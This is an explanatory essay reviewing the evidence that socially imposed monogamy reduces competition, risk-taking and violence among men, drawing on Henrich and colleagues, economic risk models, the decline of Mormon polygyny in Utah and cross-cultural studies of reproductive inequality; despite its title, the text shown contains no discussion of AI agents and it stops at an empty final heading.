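# Does imposed monogamy reduce competition and violence among men? The evidence, the history and the comparison with AI agents

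## What is normative monogamy, and what is it supposed to do?

Polygyny is the marriage of one man to two or more women at the same time. Most societies that anthropologists have described allow it, but most countries today ban it. Scholars have offered several explanations for the change, and one of the most influential is that limiting each man to one wife reduces conflict among men. According to this argument, when rich and powerful men cannot marry several women, more women are left for other men to marry, so men have less to compete over, and a society with less conflict among its men does better against its rivals.

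The biologist Richard Alexander outlined this argument in *Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), and Henrich, Boyd and Richerson developed it in full in *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (2012). According to Tom Flanagan's *Monogamy and Democracy*, Henrich made the same case in a 2010 expert report for the Crown, when the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered whether Canada's criminal ban on polygamy violates freedom of religion.

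### Marriage rules and mating

A marriage system is a community's rules about who may marry whom and how many spouses a person may have. Mating is who actually has sex and children with whom, and it can differ greatly from marriage. In Works in Progress' *More cows, more wives*, Olympia Campbell of the Toulouse School of Economics describes the Nuer of what is now South Sudan, who by custom found a wife for a kinsman who had died without heirs. A living man fathered her children, but by law they belonged to the dead man. This counts as a marriage because other people treat it as one and will enforce its obligations.

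Normative monogamy is a rule, backed by law or social sanction, that nobody may have more than one spouse at a time, even if they could afford it. Even without such a rule, many men have only one wife because they cannot support two. Researchers call this "ecologically imposed" monogamy and the rule-based kind "socially imposed", labels that go back to a 1979 paper by Alexander and four co-authors. The two look identical in a village where nobody is rich, but a man who becomes rich can marry again unless a rule forbids it.

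Henrich and colleagues also call monogamy socially imposed when nobles force it on commoners but keep several wives themselves. In *A peculiar institution?*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2009) adds the word "universal" for the stricter version, which also binds rulers and whose earliest cases he finds in ancient Greece and Rome. The difference matters a great deal for an argument about competition among men, because if the elite are exempt, the most successful men can still have several wives.

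Henrich and colleagues use "normative monogamy" to mean the full set of modern marriage laws and customs, including the rules on divorce and inheritance as well as the limit on spouses. So if monogamous societies turn out to be more peaceful, that would not show that the limit on spouses is responsible.

### How common polygyny is

According to Henrich and colleagues, about 85 per cent of recorded societies let a man marry several wives. Other counts are roughly similar. Scheidel cites one in which 186 of 1,195 societies (15.6 per cent) are monogamous, another in which 20 per cent of 348 better-known societies are monogamous, and a third in which 93 per cent of 1,154 societies accept polygyny to some degree. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, 186 societies that anthropologists chose to be geographically scattered and culturally independent, contains 153 polygynous societies, 31 monogamous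 ones and 2 in which a woman may have several husbands.

Scheidel warns against treating any of this as very precise. The people who coded the ethnographies gave each society a single label and often failed to distinguish societies that banned polygyny from those where it was merely rare. They labeled ancient Egypt and Babylonia monogamous, although rulers there kept many women. Campbell makes the opposite objection, that the standard atlas lists most hunter-gatherers as polygynous even though most of their men, having no stored wealth, could never support a second wife.

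The 85 per cent is also a share of societies, so we can infer little from it about how most people lived. Even where polygyny is legal and admired, most marriages are monogamous. *Marriage types*, a textbook chapter by Page and Hassan, reports that in 51.6 per cent of the populations that allow or prefer polygyny, fewer than a fifth of married men have more than one wife. In each of 172 native societies of western North America that Scheidel discusses, at least 60 per cent of unions were monogamous. Polygyny still matters to low-status men, because where marriageable men and women are equal in number, each additional wife a man takes leaves one fewer woman for other men to marry.

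Polygamy today is regional. Anderson and Bidner (2022), in *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, cite an estimate that 2 per cent of the world's households are polygamous. But in Togo, Chad, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Mali, more than a third of women are in polygynous marriages.

### Why the rule is a puzzle

In societies that permit polygyny, men with more wealth or status have more wives. As farming societies grew larger and less equal, polygyny among the men at the top became extreme. Henrich and colleagues note that rulers from Tonga to China assembled harems of a hundred or more women. Yet normative monogamy was adopted disproportionately by the richest and most unequal societies, where this trend would predict the most polygyny. Scheidel quotes figures from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample showing that 46 per cent of larger states had socially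 imposed monogamy, against 26 per cent of smaller states, 10 per cent of chiefdoms and 11 per cent of bands and tribes.

The men who wrote the laws in such states were mostly men who could have afforded several wives, and it is not obvious who could have made them give that up. Not all women gain from a ban, because some would be better off as the second wife of a rich man than as the only wife of a poor one. Poor men gain most clearly, but as Anderson and Bidner point out, they are seldom able to impose rules on everybody else.

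Part of the pattern can be explained without a rule. In *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2018) studied records of 11,813 people in 29 populations. They argue that settled farming made polygyny rarer because wealth became so concentrated that few men could support a second wife, and because each extra wife added less and less to the number of children a very rich man raised. This explains why most farmers had one wife, but not why a law would stop the few who could support several. Scheidel raises the same objection to older theories based on women's choice of husband, which would predict at least some polygyny among the very wealthy in developed countries today.

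### The argument, link by link

Alexander compared human nations with insect colonies. Ants and termites form enormous cooperative colonies by leaving reproduction to one or a few individuals, so the workers have little to compete over. He proposed that large human nations hold together in the opposite way, by giving everyone a roughly equal chance to reproduce. He called this "reproductive opportunity leveling" and put imposed monogamy in the same class as the graduated income tax. Young men are both the most divisive members of a society and its supply of soldiers, so a nation that keeps them from fighting one another can use them against outsiders. Alexander thought imposed monogamy had spread largely "by conquest". He cited supporting correlations, such as one between imposed monogamy and large, cohesive nations, but admitted that nobody yet knew how monogamy had become the norm.

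Henrich and colleagues turned the idea into a chain of claims that researchers can test one at a time:

1. The rule lowers reproductive skew, meaning how unequally offspring are distributed among men. A rich man can no longer convert his wealth into a third wife and her children.
2. Fewer men stay unmarried, because women who would have become second or third wives marry somebody else.
3. Men take fewer risks. A poor man with a fair prospect of marrying has something to lose, and a rich man gains less by climbing further.
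4. Crime and violence fall, including murder, rape, assault, robbery and fraud.
5. The society does better against others. Safety encourages trade and investment, and men put into work and children what they would otherwise have spent on finding wives.
6. The rule spreads, as societies that have it displace the others or serve as their model.

The last two links describe cultural group selection, in which norms spread because groups that hold them outcompete groups that do not, or because other groups imitate the successful ones. It need not involve war, and nobody has to understand why the norm works. In this argument, the process resolves the puzzle of the powerful men, because a rule can disadvantage the elite of every society that adopts it and still spread if the societies themselves gain enough. But some society has to adopt the rule first, and the rule has to survive resistance from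 rich men there. Henrich and colleagues suggest that Christianity may have helped by giving the rule divine backing and by determining which royal heirs were legitimate.

Their paper also makes claims about the age gap between spouses, fertility, quarrels among co-wives and children's health. These could be right or wrong independently of the claims about male competition. For example, a finding that children do worse in polygynous households is not evidence that unmarried men turn to crime.

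The authors were fairly open about which parts were weak:

- **Link 1.** Their main historical case is the Mormons of the nineteenth-century United States, whose marriages became monogamous under government pressure. They concede that the data "cannot causally isolate" the effect of the rule, since much else changed in the same decades.
- **Links 2 and 4.** They call their cross-country statistics a "preliminary analysis". The measure of polygyny was crude, the figures on inequality were incomplete, and national averages reveal little about individual men.
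- **Link 3.** They claim only "preliminary support" for the proposed psychology of risk and impatience. It came from experiments with prisoners, smokers and drug users, which is some distance from comparing men under different marriage rules.
- **Link 5.** They had no direct evidence that monogamous marriage makes fathers invest more in their children. They also doubted that the benefits extend beyond very complex societies, those with standing armies, developed commerce and skilled trades.

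The restriction in link 5 matters because polygyny might serve some societies better. Henrich and colleagues allow this for a society that lives by raiding, which can use a large supply of men who need plunder or captives to get a wife. *The biology of cultural conflict* (Berns and Atran, 2012), which introduced the journal issue containing Henrich and colleagues' paper, likewise remarks that such men can be channelled into armies. A surplus of unmarried men may therefore help a group in some kinds of competition with other groups, though it is a disadvantage in others.

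Henrich and colleagues hardly tested link 6. They concentrated on monogamy's effects on people and left the detailed history aside, noting that historians had found the European record at least consistent with their account. Most of the case for how the rule spread is therefore an inference from its supposed benefits.

### Ways around the rule

Limiting a man to one wife does not limit how many sexual partners or children he has. Greek and Roman husbands could have only one wife, and a Greek husband was not supposed to live with a concubine, but Scheidel shows that neither law nor custom stopped married men from having sex with the women they enslaved, and some fathered children that way. Most of these women came from outside the citizen population, so the practice did not reduce the number of wives available to poorer citizens. Under such an arrangement, nearly every citizen could marry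 while rich men still had more children, so link 2 could hold quite well even though link 1 failed.

Infidelity has the same potential, though how common it is varies enormously. Henrich and colleagues point to nineteenth-century Europe, where births outside marriage were too few to matter demographically even though many adults married late or never. Evidently, norms can sometimes constrain mating as well as marriage.

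In serial marriage, a man divorces or is widowed and then marries again, often to a younger woman. Ross and colleagues treat it as a form of polygyny because it lets some men have children with several women over a lifetime, and all those children have a claim on their father's property. Page and Hassan cite a study from the United States in which men with three or more successive wives had 19 per cent more children than men with one. But among the Pimbwe of Tanzania, men who married more often had no more children. Serial marriage leaves a divorced wife free to marry another man, so it can make men's reproduction more unequal without shutting as many men out of marriage as polygyny does.

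### What a rule does and why it spread

The first four links concern the effects of monogamy on men, and the sixth concerns history. A rule can have an effect without having spread because of it. Henrich and colleagues accept this for part of their own theory, saying that the rule may have spread because of its effect on crime, with greater equality between the sexes and calmer households as by-products.

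The effect on crime could be a by-product. Scheidel judges that the data available in 2009 could not settle whether monogamy made Western societies successful or merely accompanied whatever did. Countries that banned polygyny while modernising along Western lines were adopting many European institutions at once, and he sees no sign that they thought monogamy would make them more competitive. Anderson and Bidner describe how a rule could prevail because it suits whichever group has the power to impose it, whether or not society as a whole benefits. In a 2026 study, Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda favour the protection of inherited property over peace among men as the explanation for monogamy, according to the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies*.

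If one of these accounts is right, link 6 fails, but monogamy might still make men less violent. Likewise, good evidence that marriage calms men down would not show that any society adopted or kept the rule for that reason. Campbell observes that norms can also take on new functions after their original cause has gone. Ross and colleagues suggest that the rival accounts might fit together if individual self-interest made monogamy common in some farming populations and competition between groups then spread it to others.

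## Why would polygyny make men take greater risks?

Link 3 of the argument, that men take fewer risks under monogamy, rests on different reasoning for men at the bottom and men near the top.

### Twenty men and twenty women

Henrich and colleagues use an imaginary society of 20 men and 20 women to illustrate what polygyny does to low-ranking men. They rank the men by status, from chief executives down to unemployed men who dropped out of high school. The top 12 men each marry one woman. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third and the top man a fourth.

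| Men, by rank | Wives each | Wives in total | Wives each under monogamy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3rd to 5th | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 6th to 12th | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 13th to 20th | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the 12 husbands have only one wife and none has more than four, yet eight of the 20 men, or 40 per cent, have no wife. If men and women are equal in number and every woman marries, the share of men who marry depends only on the average number of wives per husband, and equals one divided by that average. Here the average is 1.67, but even an average of 1.25 would leave a fifth of men single.

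Henrich and colleagues state that they assume equal numbers of men and women. They also leave out any age gap between spouses. Demographers object that a growing population in which men marry younger women can supply many of the extra wives that polygyny requires.

### A poor bet that is worth taking

Suppose a bride's family asks for ten cattle as bridewealth, the payment from the groom or his kin, and a young man owns six. He can join a raid that gives him a one-in-three chance of doubling his herd to 12 and a two-in-three chance of losing it all. On average he would end up with four cattle, two fewer than he has now. But he can't marry with only six, so the raid is his best chance of marrying.

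Now suppose that a ban on polygyny leaves enough unmarried women for him to be sure of a wife. He should then stay at home, whether or not he needs cattle to marry. If he needs five, raiding would risk a marriage he could otherwise count on. If he can marry however poor he is, raiding would not improve his chance of marrying, and he would lose two cattle on average.

| | Stays at home | Joins the raid |
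| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of cattle afterwards | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of marrying if a wife costs ten cattle | none | 1 in 3 |
| Chance of marrying if a wife costs five cattle | certain | 1 in 3 |
| Chance of marrying if every man can marry | certain | certain |

Saving would be a safer way to reach ten cattle, but it cannot work for everybody. In the society of 20 men, every woman already has a husband, so if all eight unmarried men saved enough, families could ask for more cattle. An unmarried man therefore has to get ahead of another man to marry. Raiding has the same limit, since it changes which men marry but not how many. Henrich and colleagues expect such men to be impatient as well as reckless. This makes sense because years of careful work are worth less to a man who expects to be single at the end of them.

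Cattle raiding among the Kuria of Tanzania is one example. Henrich and colleagues cite research showing that young Kuria men without sisters are much more likely to go on raids. A sister's marriage brings in bridewealth, and men without that income see raiding as necessary to marry.

*An Evolutionary Model of Taste for Risk*, by the economists Rubin and Paul (1979), made a similar argument about income. According to Collins in *What is the objective?*, it measured a man's success by his number of mates, so an income too low to attract one added nothing to his success. Once he had a mate, he would need a very large increase in income to attract a second, while a small loss might lose him the first. The same man could therefore be reckless before marriage and cautious after it. He need not work this out, because natural selection could favour a tendency to gamble when prospects are poor if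 men who had it left more children.

The argument so far assumes that a man wants only a wife. A man who also values comfort and safety might prefer to stay single and keep his six cattle, but *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hopkins, 2012) shows that he may still gamble. In its model, people start with different amounts of wealth, spend some of it competing for ranked rewards, such as better marriages, and live on the rest. They all dislike risk in both their consumption and their rewards, but some still accept a gamble before the contest because winning would move them ahead of their rivals.

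In one of the paper's numerical examples, wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5. When rewards range from 0.25 to 0.75, everybody avoids gambling. When they range from 0.1 to 0.9, with the same average, roughly the poorest third, those with wealth below about 2.4, are willing to gamble. Hopkins also finds that if the lowest reward is close enough to zero, people at the bottom will gamble however rich they are in absolute terms, and that guaranteeing a decent minimum makes them less willing to take risks. Limiting each man to one wife would raise the lowest reward and reduce the highest.

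The published version, Hopkins (2018), separates two kinds of inequality. Greater inequality in rewards increases risk-taking, but greater inequality in starting wealth reduces it. When men are close together in wealth, a small gain takes a man past many rivals, so making wealth more equal without making marriage more equal could encourage risk-taking. Hopkins cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that found more risk-taking where inequality was higher, but suggests that unequal rewards may cause both the risk-taking and the inequality, since risk-taking itself makes wealth more unequal. A wider range of rewards does not necessarily make everyone take more risks, because people who spend more on competing have less to live on, which tends to make them cautious.

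### Contests that pay by rank

Men near the top have a different reason to take risks. In the society of 20 men, the second-ranked man would gain a fourth wife by overtaking the first, and the fifth would gain two more wives by reaching the top. Under monogamy, neither would gain another wife by rising in rank. Henrich and colleagues argue that when the payoff slope (the extra reward for each step up in rank) is steep, high-status men may make dangerous bids for power in the hope of acquiring a harem.

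They support this with tournament theory, the branch of economics that studies contests in which rewards depend on rank. A contestant who is losing has good reason to choose a risky strategy. Playing safe will probably leave him behind, while a gamble might put him ahead, and finishing far behind is often little worse than finishing just behind. The leader would usually prefer to play safe. But when the top prize is much larger than the next, he knows his rivals will gamble, and he may have to take more risk himself to stay in front.

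Henrich and colleagues review studies of several such contests:

- **Motor racing.** Races with larger gaps between the prizes have more accidents.
- **Mutual funds.** Managers whose funds are behind similar ones at mid-year move into riskier investments than managers who are ahead. A fund's ranking affects how much money investors put into it, and that affects the manager's pay.
- **Laboratory games.** Players who are losing choose the risky option more often, and the leader's choice depends on the size of his lead. The losing player's preference for risk can disappear when both players' gambles are likely to turn out the same way, presumably because taking the same gamble as the leader does little to close the gap.

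The evidence from mutual funds and laboratory games mostly shows that people who are behind take more risks than people who are ahead. The claim about monogamy also depends on people taking fewer risks when rewards become more equal. The racing evidence bears more directly on this because it compares contests with different prizes, though races with large prize gaps might also attract different drivers. Henrich and colleagues report that in sport more generally, the size and spread of prize money predict riskier choices by everyone, including the leaders.

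The evidence from drivers and fund managers applies to marriage only by analogy. They chose to enter their contests, compete for money and can usually try again next season. Most of their risks are legal. These studies give no reason to think that a man who wants to rise in status will rob somebody rather than start a business or emigrate. Which risks he takes must depend on his other options, so a steeper payoff slope could produce more violence in one society and more long-distance trade in another.

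Experiments on status and risk are closer to the psychology that Henrich and colleagues propose, but at least one gave narrower results than their argument would suggest. Ermer et al. (2008) tested how other people's status affects the risks men and women take. They found extra risk-taking only among men, only in front of people of equal status, and only when the problem concerned a loss of resources. This fits rivalry between men of similar rank better than it fits general recklessness among low-status men.

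### What a limit on wives leaves in place

Under normative monogamy, higher rank no longer brings a man more wives at a time. In the society of 20 men, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked men now have one wife each. Men still want status, and rank still brings wealth and political office. They also still compete over whom they marry, and where divorce is allowed, a successful man can marry again.

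Competition over whom to marry can be enough to make gambling worthwhile. In earlier economic models, men took risks for the prospect of additional wives, but Zhang (2020), in *Pre-matching gambles*, assumes that everybody has at most one spouse. Each man and woman has a quality between 0 and 1, which could stand for wealth or education, and the benefit of a marriage is the product of the spouses' qualities. In Zhang's first example, people marry partners of equal quality and split the benefit equally, so a man of quality 0.5 gets half of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

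Suppose that before marrying he can take a gamble with equal chances of making his quality 0.4 or 0.6. If he loses he gets 0.08, and if he wins he gets 0.18, an average of 0.13. A gamble with equal chances of making his quality 0 or 1 is better still, with an average of 0.25. He would accept any all-or-nothing gamble with more than a one-in-four chance of success, even though it could cut his expected quality nearly in half. He gains because he can marry a different woman depending on how the gamble turns out. If his partner were fixed in advance, a fair gamble would not benefit him.

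Zhang and Zou (2023), in *A marriage-market perspective on risk-taking and career choices*, apply similar reasoning to work, where men are more likely than women to enter occupations in which pay varies widely. So men who do better still gain in the marriage market under monogamy. Monogamy should reduce risk-taking if a better match is worth less to a man than additional wives would be, and if it spares men at the bottom from having no wife. Both conditions seem plausible, but we can't tell from the models how large the difference is in any real society.

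The benefit to men at the bottom also depends on whether there are enough women. Hopkins (2013), a draft with an explicit model of marriage, finds that as the ratio of men to women rises, men who can only just marry, or only just can't, take more risks. Other researchers predict that when women are scarce, men will court rather than fight.

### Would natural selection favour competitive men?

The reasoning so far has assumed that a man gains by having more wives, an assumption the economist Alger (2021) drops in *On the evolution of male competitiveness*. In Alger's model, children need food, care and protection. A father must divide the food he provides among all his children, but a wall around the village protects them all at once. If children depend heavily on their father for food, he may raise fewer surviving children with two wives than with one.

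Alger then pairs men at random. Each man starts with one girlfriend. If both men give way, each marries his own girlfriend. If only one competes, he marries both women, and if both compete, each has an even chance of marrying both. A man left without a wife has no children. In the table, M1 is the number of surviving children a man has with one wife, and M2 is the number he has with two.

| | Rival gives way | Rival competes |
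| --- | --- | --- |
| **Man gives way** | M1 | 0 |
| **Man competes** | M2 | M2 ÷ 2 |

In Alger's model, sons inherit their father's competitiveness. Alger looks for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning that once nearly everybody follows one, it leaves more children than any rare alternative. Giving way is stable only if a man raises more children with one wife (M1) than with two (M2). Suppose he raises four with one wife and three with two. If all the other men gave way, a lone competitor would have three children while they had four, so his sons would not take over. But if two wives meant six children, competitors would spread until everyone competed. The average man would then have three children, compared with four if everyone gave way.

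Competing is stable in both cases, because a man who gives way in a population of competitors ends up with no children. This lends some support to the idea of a rule, since men can be stuck in a contest that leaves them worse off on average, and no man can do better by holding back alone. A rule that restrained all of them at once might end the contest, although Alger does not model one. The model also suggests that a ban would sometimes change little, because in a peaceful population where men do best with one wife, nobody gains by competing for a second.

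Kinship makes peace easier. If few men leave the group they were born in, a rare peaceful man has some chance of meeting a peaceful relative. Competing stops being stable once that chance exceeds M2/(2M1), which is 3/8 in the first example and 3/4 in the second. The other results of a fight also matter, because taking a rival's land makes it easier to support a second wife and injuries make it harder.

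Alger also considers what happens if women can refuse to share a husband. When the loser is not much poorer than the winner, the second woman prefers to marry the loser, so both men have one wife each. Competing can still be a stable strategy even though every marriage is monogamous, because men are now fighting over productive resources and a man who gives way to a competitor is still left with nothing.

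These results concern inherited tendencies that evolve over many generations, whereas Henrich and colleagues' argument relies mainly on men adjusting their behaviour when their prospects change. A twentieth-century marriage law could not have worked by changing inherited tendencies. "Competition" in Alger's model could also mean anything from combat to a poetry contest, so the model does not predict how violent men will be. It leaves out infidelity, unequal numbers of men and women, and inherited wealth. Alger suspects that such omitted factors drove most polygyny, since inherited wealth can give some men a much better chance of winning than others, however competitive they all are.

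## Did imposing monogamy make men's reproductive success more equal?

Link 1 of the argument is that a rule limiting men to one wife makes men more equal in how many children they have. Henrich and colleagues support this with the history of the Mormons in Utah and a comparison of 18 societies. Both use a measure from evolutionary biology called the opportunity for selection.

### Measuring inequality in reproduction

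The opportunity for selection, I, is the variance in reproductive success divided by the square of its mean:

I = variance ÷ mean²

Biologists write I as Im for males and If for females. It can also describe how unequally men acquire wives. In the imaginary society of 20 men, the mean is one wife per man. The top man has three more than the mean, so he adds 3² = 9 to the sum of squared differences from the mean. The second man adds 4, and the three men with two wives and the eight with none add 1 each. The sum is 24, so the variance is 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2, and since the mean is 1, I is also 1.2. If every man marries once, I is 0.

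Dividing by the square of the mean makes populations with large and small families comparable. If every wife had five children, the variance in the number of children per man would be 30, but Im would still be 1.2.

Real couples differ in how many children they raise, so Im is above 0 even when everybody marries once. Suppose half the wives raise two children and half raise six, which makes If 0.25. If people marry once and have children only with their spouses, each husband has as many children as his wife, so Im is also 0.25 and Im/If is 1. If the same women instead marry as in the polygynous version, and which men get the larger families is random, Im rises to about 1.4 and the ratio to between 5 and 6. The ratio therefore shows how much more unequal reproduction is among men than among women. But it can also fall when women's reproduction becomes more unequal and men's does not change.

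Neither number measures how hard men compete. If the 20 men had drawn lots for wives, the opportunity for selection (*I*) would still be 1.2, though nobody could have gained by fighting or getting rich. Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009), in *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, point out that even when mating is random, reproduction can be more unequal in one sex than in the other if the sexes differ in how soon they can mate again. Selection acts only if success depends on some trait, such as strength. Men who all end up with one wife each may still have competed fiercely over whom to marry, as in Zhang's model. The opportunity for selection thus measures the scope for competition or, as Collins (2013) puts it in *Sexual selection on the American frontier*, an upper limit on how fast evolution could go.

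Brown and colleagues put more weight on the Bateman gradient, the number of extra children associated with each extra mate. This is closer to the quantity that matters in Henrich and colleagues' argument, which is how much a man stands to gain from another wife.

### The end of plural marriage in Utah

The Mormons of nineteenth-century Utah allowed a man to have several wives. The campaign against Mormon polygamy, which Henrich and colleagues date from the 1840s, used military and financial pressure as well as the law. Congress banned polygamy in the US territories in 1862, and the church officially gave up the practice in 1890.

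*Mating system change reduces the strength of sexual selection* (Moorad, Promislow and colleagues, 2011) used genealogical records to study Utahns born between 1830 and 1894. Almost 18 per cent of the married men born in 1833 had several wives, compared with less than 1 per cent of those born at the end of the period. Im/If fell from 2.4 to 1.17. Henrich and colleagues write as though the 2.4 dated from 1830, but Moorad and colleagues grouped people by year of birth. The 2.4 describes men who turned 20 in about 1850, while the youngest men in the study turned 20 in 1914, long after the church had abandoned plural marriage.

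Henrich and colleagues state that competition within the sexes dropped "by more than eight times", but the ratio itself roughly halved. They appear to have compared how far the ratio was above 1 at the start and the end (1.4 divided by 0.17 is a little over eight). Subtracting 1 makes some sense, because at a ratio of 1 men's reproduction is no more unequal than women's. But when the final ratio is close to 1, a small change in it greatly alters the result. Had the ratio ended at 1.05 instead of 1.17, the same method would have given a 28-fold drop. Moorad and colleagues themselves estimate that the strength of sexual selection fell by 58 per cent.

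The gain from an extra wife also fell. According to Collins's summary of the study, each additional mate was associated with 5.87 more children among men born in the 1830s and 1.92 more among men born in the 1890s. Early in the period, men with several wives had children faster and for longer. By the end, most men who had more than one wife had married them in succession, which lengthened the time in which they had children but slowed the rate. The fall in the gain per wife supports the claim that monogamy flattens the payoff slope more directly than the change in Im/If does. However, some of the early figure may reflect wealth or health, since men who could attract several wives might have had larger families anyway.

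It is harder to tell how much of this the ban caused. Henrich and colleagues concede that much else changed in Utah besides the mating system. For example, mortality was falling and couples were beginning to limit births, and both affect Im and If under any marriage rule. Michael Wade, who co-wrote the study, disagreed in Live Science's *Polygamy Good for Men, Bad for Women*, saying that "nothing else changes" apart from the mating system.

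The number of men per 100 women also rose, which might have made second wives harder to find even without a ban. But a shortage of women is a weak explanation once the age gap between spouses is considered. FAIR (2010), an organisation that defends the Mormon church, cites figures by the historian Kathryn Daynes for people aged 15 to 29, which show 93 men per 100 women in 1860, 100 in 1870 and 105 in 1880. Men married about five years later than women, however, and when FAIR compares men aged 20 to 34 with women aged 15 to 29, the number of men per 100 women rises only from 86 to 90.

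Plural marriage disappeared almost completely, which very likely made the number of wives per man more equal. However, data from a single population cannot show how much Im/If would have fallen in a similar community that kept the practice. A high Im/If also does not prove that poorer Mormons went without wives, because unmarried men were less common in counties with Mormon polygyny than elsewhere in the West in the 1880 census, according to *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*.

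### Eighteen societies

Henrich and colleagues also used figures that Brown and colleagues had collected from 18 populations, six with monogamous norms and 12 without. They report that opportunities for sexual selection were 6.4 times greater in the populations without monogamous norms. The average ratio was 2.20 in those populations and 1.19 in the others, which is less than twice as high, so the 6.4 figure also seems to compare how far each ratio exceeds 1.

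Many of the published ratios also do not fit Brown and colleagues' formula for I, which divides the variance by the square of the mean. Most of them match the variance divided by the mean alone. The error changes the ratio a lot when the men and women in a sample had different average numbers of children. Among the Dogon of Mali, men averaged 6.1 children with a variance of 10.7, and women averaged 3.2 with a variance of 2.3. The formula gives an Im of 0.29 and an If of 0.22, a ratio of 1.28. The published ratio is 2.47, which Henrich and colleagues cite as similar to the early Utah figure.

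| Population | Marriage system | Im/If as published | Im/If from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, 1745–1900 | Monogamy | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sweden, 1825–1896 | Monogamy | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Yomut Turkmen, Iran | Polygyny | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Kipsigis, Kenya | Polygyny | 2.52 | 1.52 |
| Dogon, Mali | Polygyny | 2.47 | 1.28 |
| Ache, Paraguay | Serial monogamy | 5.16 | 6.23 |
| Average of the six | Monogamy | 1.19 | 1.21 |
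| Average of the 12 | Polygyny or serial monogamy | 2.20 | 1.96 |

With the formula, the excess over 1 is about 4.6 times as large in the 12 societies as in the six. Much of that difference comes from the Ache. Their figures are based on only 48 men and 25 women, and Brown and colleagues class them as serially monogamous, not polygynous. Without the Ache, the excess is less than three times as large.

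The unequal averages for men and women are a reason to treat these figures with caution. Every child has one father and one mother, so in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, both sexes must have the same average number of children. Dogon men could average nearly twice as many as Dogon women only because the samples did not cover such a population.

Men's reproductive success probably does vary more, relative to women's, in polygynous societies than in monogamous ones. Brown and colleagues also compared the variances without dividing by the mean, and found significantly higher male-to-female ratios in the polygynous societies. But the groups overlap, and Brown told Science News' *Males, females swap sex-role stereotypes* that men and women had similar variation in half of the 18 populations.

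Henrich and colleagues argue that comparing diverse societies helps because each has its own history. This argument is weaker for the six monogamous societies, which are Finland, Norway, Sweden, the United States, Dominica and Pitcairn Island. The other 12 are mostly small populations of foragers, herders and farmers in Africa and South America. They differ from the six in wealth, medicine and inheritance as well as in how many wives a man may have.

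### Ninety societies and 49 other mammals

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) used far more data, with records of 80,223 people in 90 societies and comparable figures for 49 other species. It also used a better measure than *I*, which can make a population with small families look unequal when only chance is at work. If births were purely random, the variance would be about equal to the mean, so *I* would be about 0.5 where people average two children and 0.125 where they average eight. Mixing younger and older adults can also make a population look more unequal than it is, because the younger ones have had less time to have children.

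Ross and colleagues' measure, the multinomial index (M), adjusts for both. M is 0 when children are distributed as they would be if everyone had the same underlying rate of reproduction, positive when reproduction is more unequal than that, and negative when it is more equal.

On average, men's reproduction was less unequal than that of other male mammals, including other primates. Women's was about as unequal as that of other female mammals, so the gap between the sexes was smaller in humans. Humans were still well within the mammalian range.

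The authors then sorted the 90 societies into 43 that required monogamy, 33 where polygyny was tolerated but rare, and 14 where it was a cultural norm, typically with more than a fifth of married women in polygynous marriages. If link 1 is right, men's reproduction should be most equal in the first group, but it was not significantly more equal there than in the others. The difference in reproductive inequality between men and women was larger under normative polygyny than under required monogamy, by 0.13 on the study's transformed scale (89 per cent credible interval 0.05 to 0.20). But this was due as much to greater inequality among monogamous women as to less inequality among monogamous men. Greater inequality among women could also lower Im/If in monogamous societies, so the earlier comparisons are weaker evidence about men than they appear.

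The paper's mathematical model suggests why. Land and food have to be divided among a man's children, and where such resources are scarce and unequally owned, a rich couple can raise many more children than a poor one. Imposing monogamy doesn't reduce that inequality. It also makes women's reproduction more unequal, because a rich man's land supports one woman's children instead of several women's. The pattern is more extreme in other mammals. In the eight monogamous species in the sample, male reproduction was at least as unequal as in the 41 polygynous ones, and female reproduction was much more unequal.

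Polygyny may still make men's reproduction more unequal. The three categories are crude, and only 14 societies were in the most polygynous one. Ross and colleagues also had a continuous measure for 19 populations, the share of women whose husbands had more than one wife, and men's reproduction was more unequal where that share was higher. Societies that banned polygyny were almost the same as those that allowed it but had little of it. The amount of polygyny therefore seems to matter more than whether it is banned, so a ban should have the most effect where many men would otherwise have several wives, as in Utah.

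### Why men's reproduction is fairly equal even with polygyny

Marriage rules cannot fully explain why humans differ from other mammals, because polygynous human societies also differ from polygynous mammals. The gap between the sexes was 0.80 smaller in the human societies, about six times the difference between human marriage systems. Ross and colleagues attribute much of the difference between humans and other mammals to children's need for care from both parents. A male who provides little besides sperm can have offspring with many females with little loss to each. A human father has to divide what he provides, as in Alger's model. He therefore gains less from another wife, and women have less reason to accept a husband who is already married.

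This cannot be the whole explanation either. In the model, if fathers' resources mattered so much that men gained almost nothing from a second wife, and if those resources were very unequal, reproduction would be highly unequal among women as well as among men. Mammals whose young depend on several adults for food show this pattern, but humans do not.

Ross and colleagues also found that reproductive inequality was much the same among foragers, herders, farmers and people in market economies, although wealth is much more unequal in some of these economies than in others. They infer that social norms limit polygyny. The inference is indirect because they had no wealth data for individuals and used the type of economy as a rough substitute.

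Borgerhoff Mulder, who co-wrote the 2023 study, writes in *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography* (2024) that researchers have little precise understanding of what limits the variation among men. The results also changed between versions of the analysis. In an earlier version that Borgerhoff Mulder describes, with 97 societies, humans differed from other mammals mainly because women's reproduction was more unequal, while in the published version it was mainly because men's was less unequal.

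If fathers' contributions are an important limit, the effect of a ban should depend on how much a second wife reduces the number of children the first has. Collins reports that in Utah, each additional wife a man took was associated with only 0.06 fewer children for each of his other wives among people born in the 1830s, but 1.11 fewer among those born in the 1890s.

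## Does polygyny leave many men without wives?

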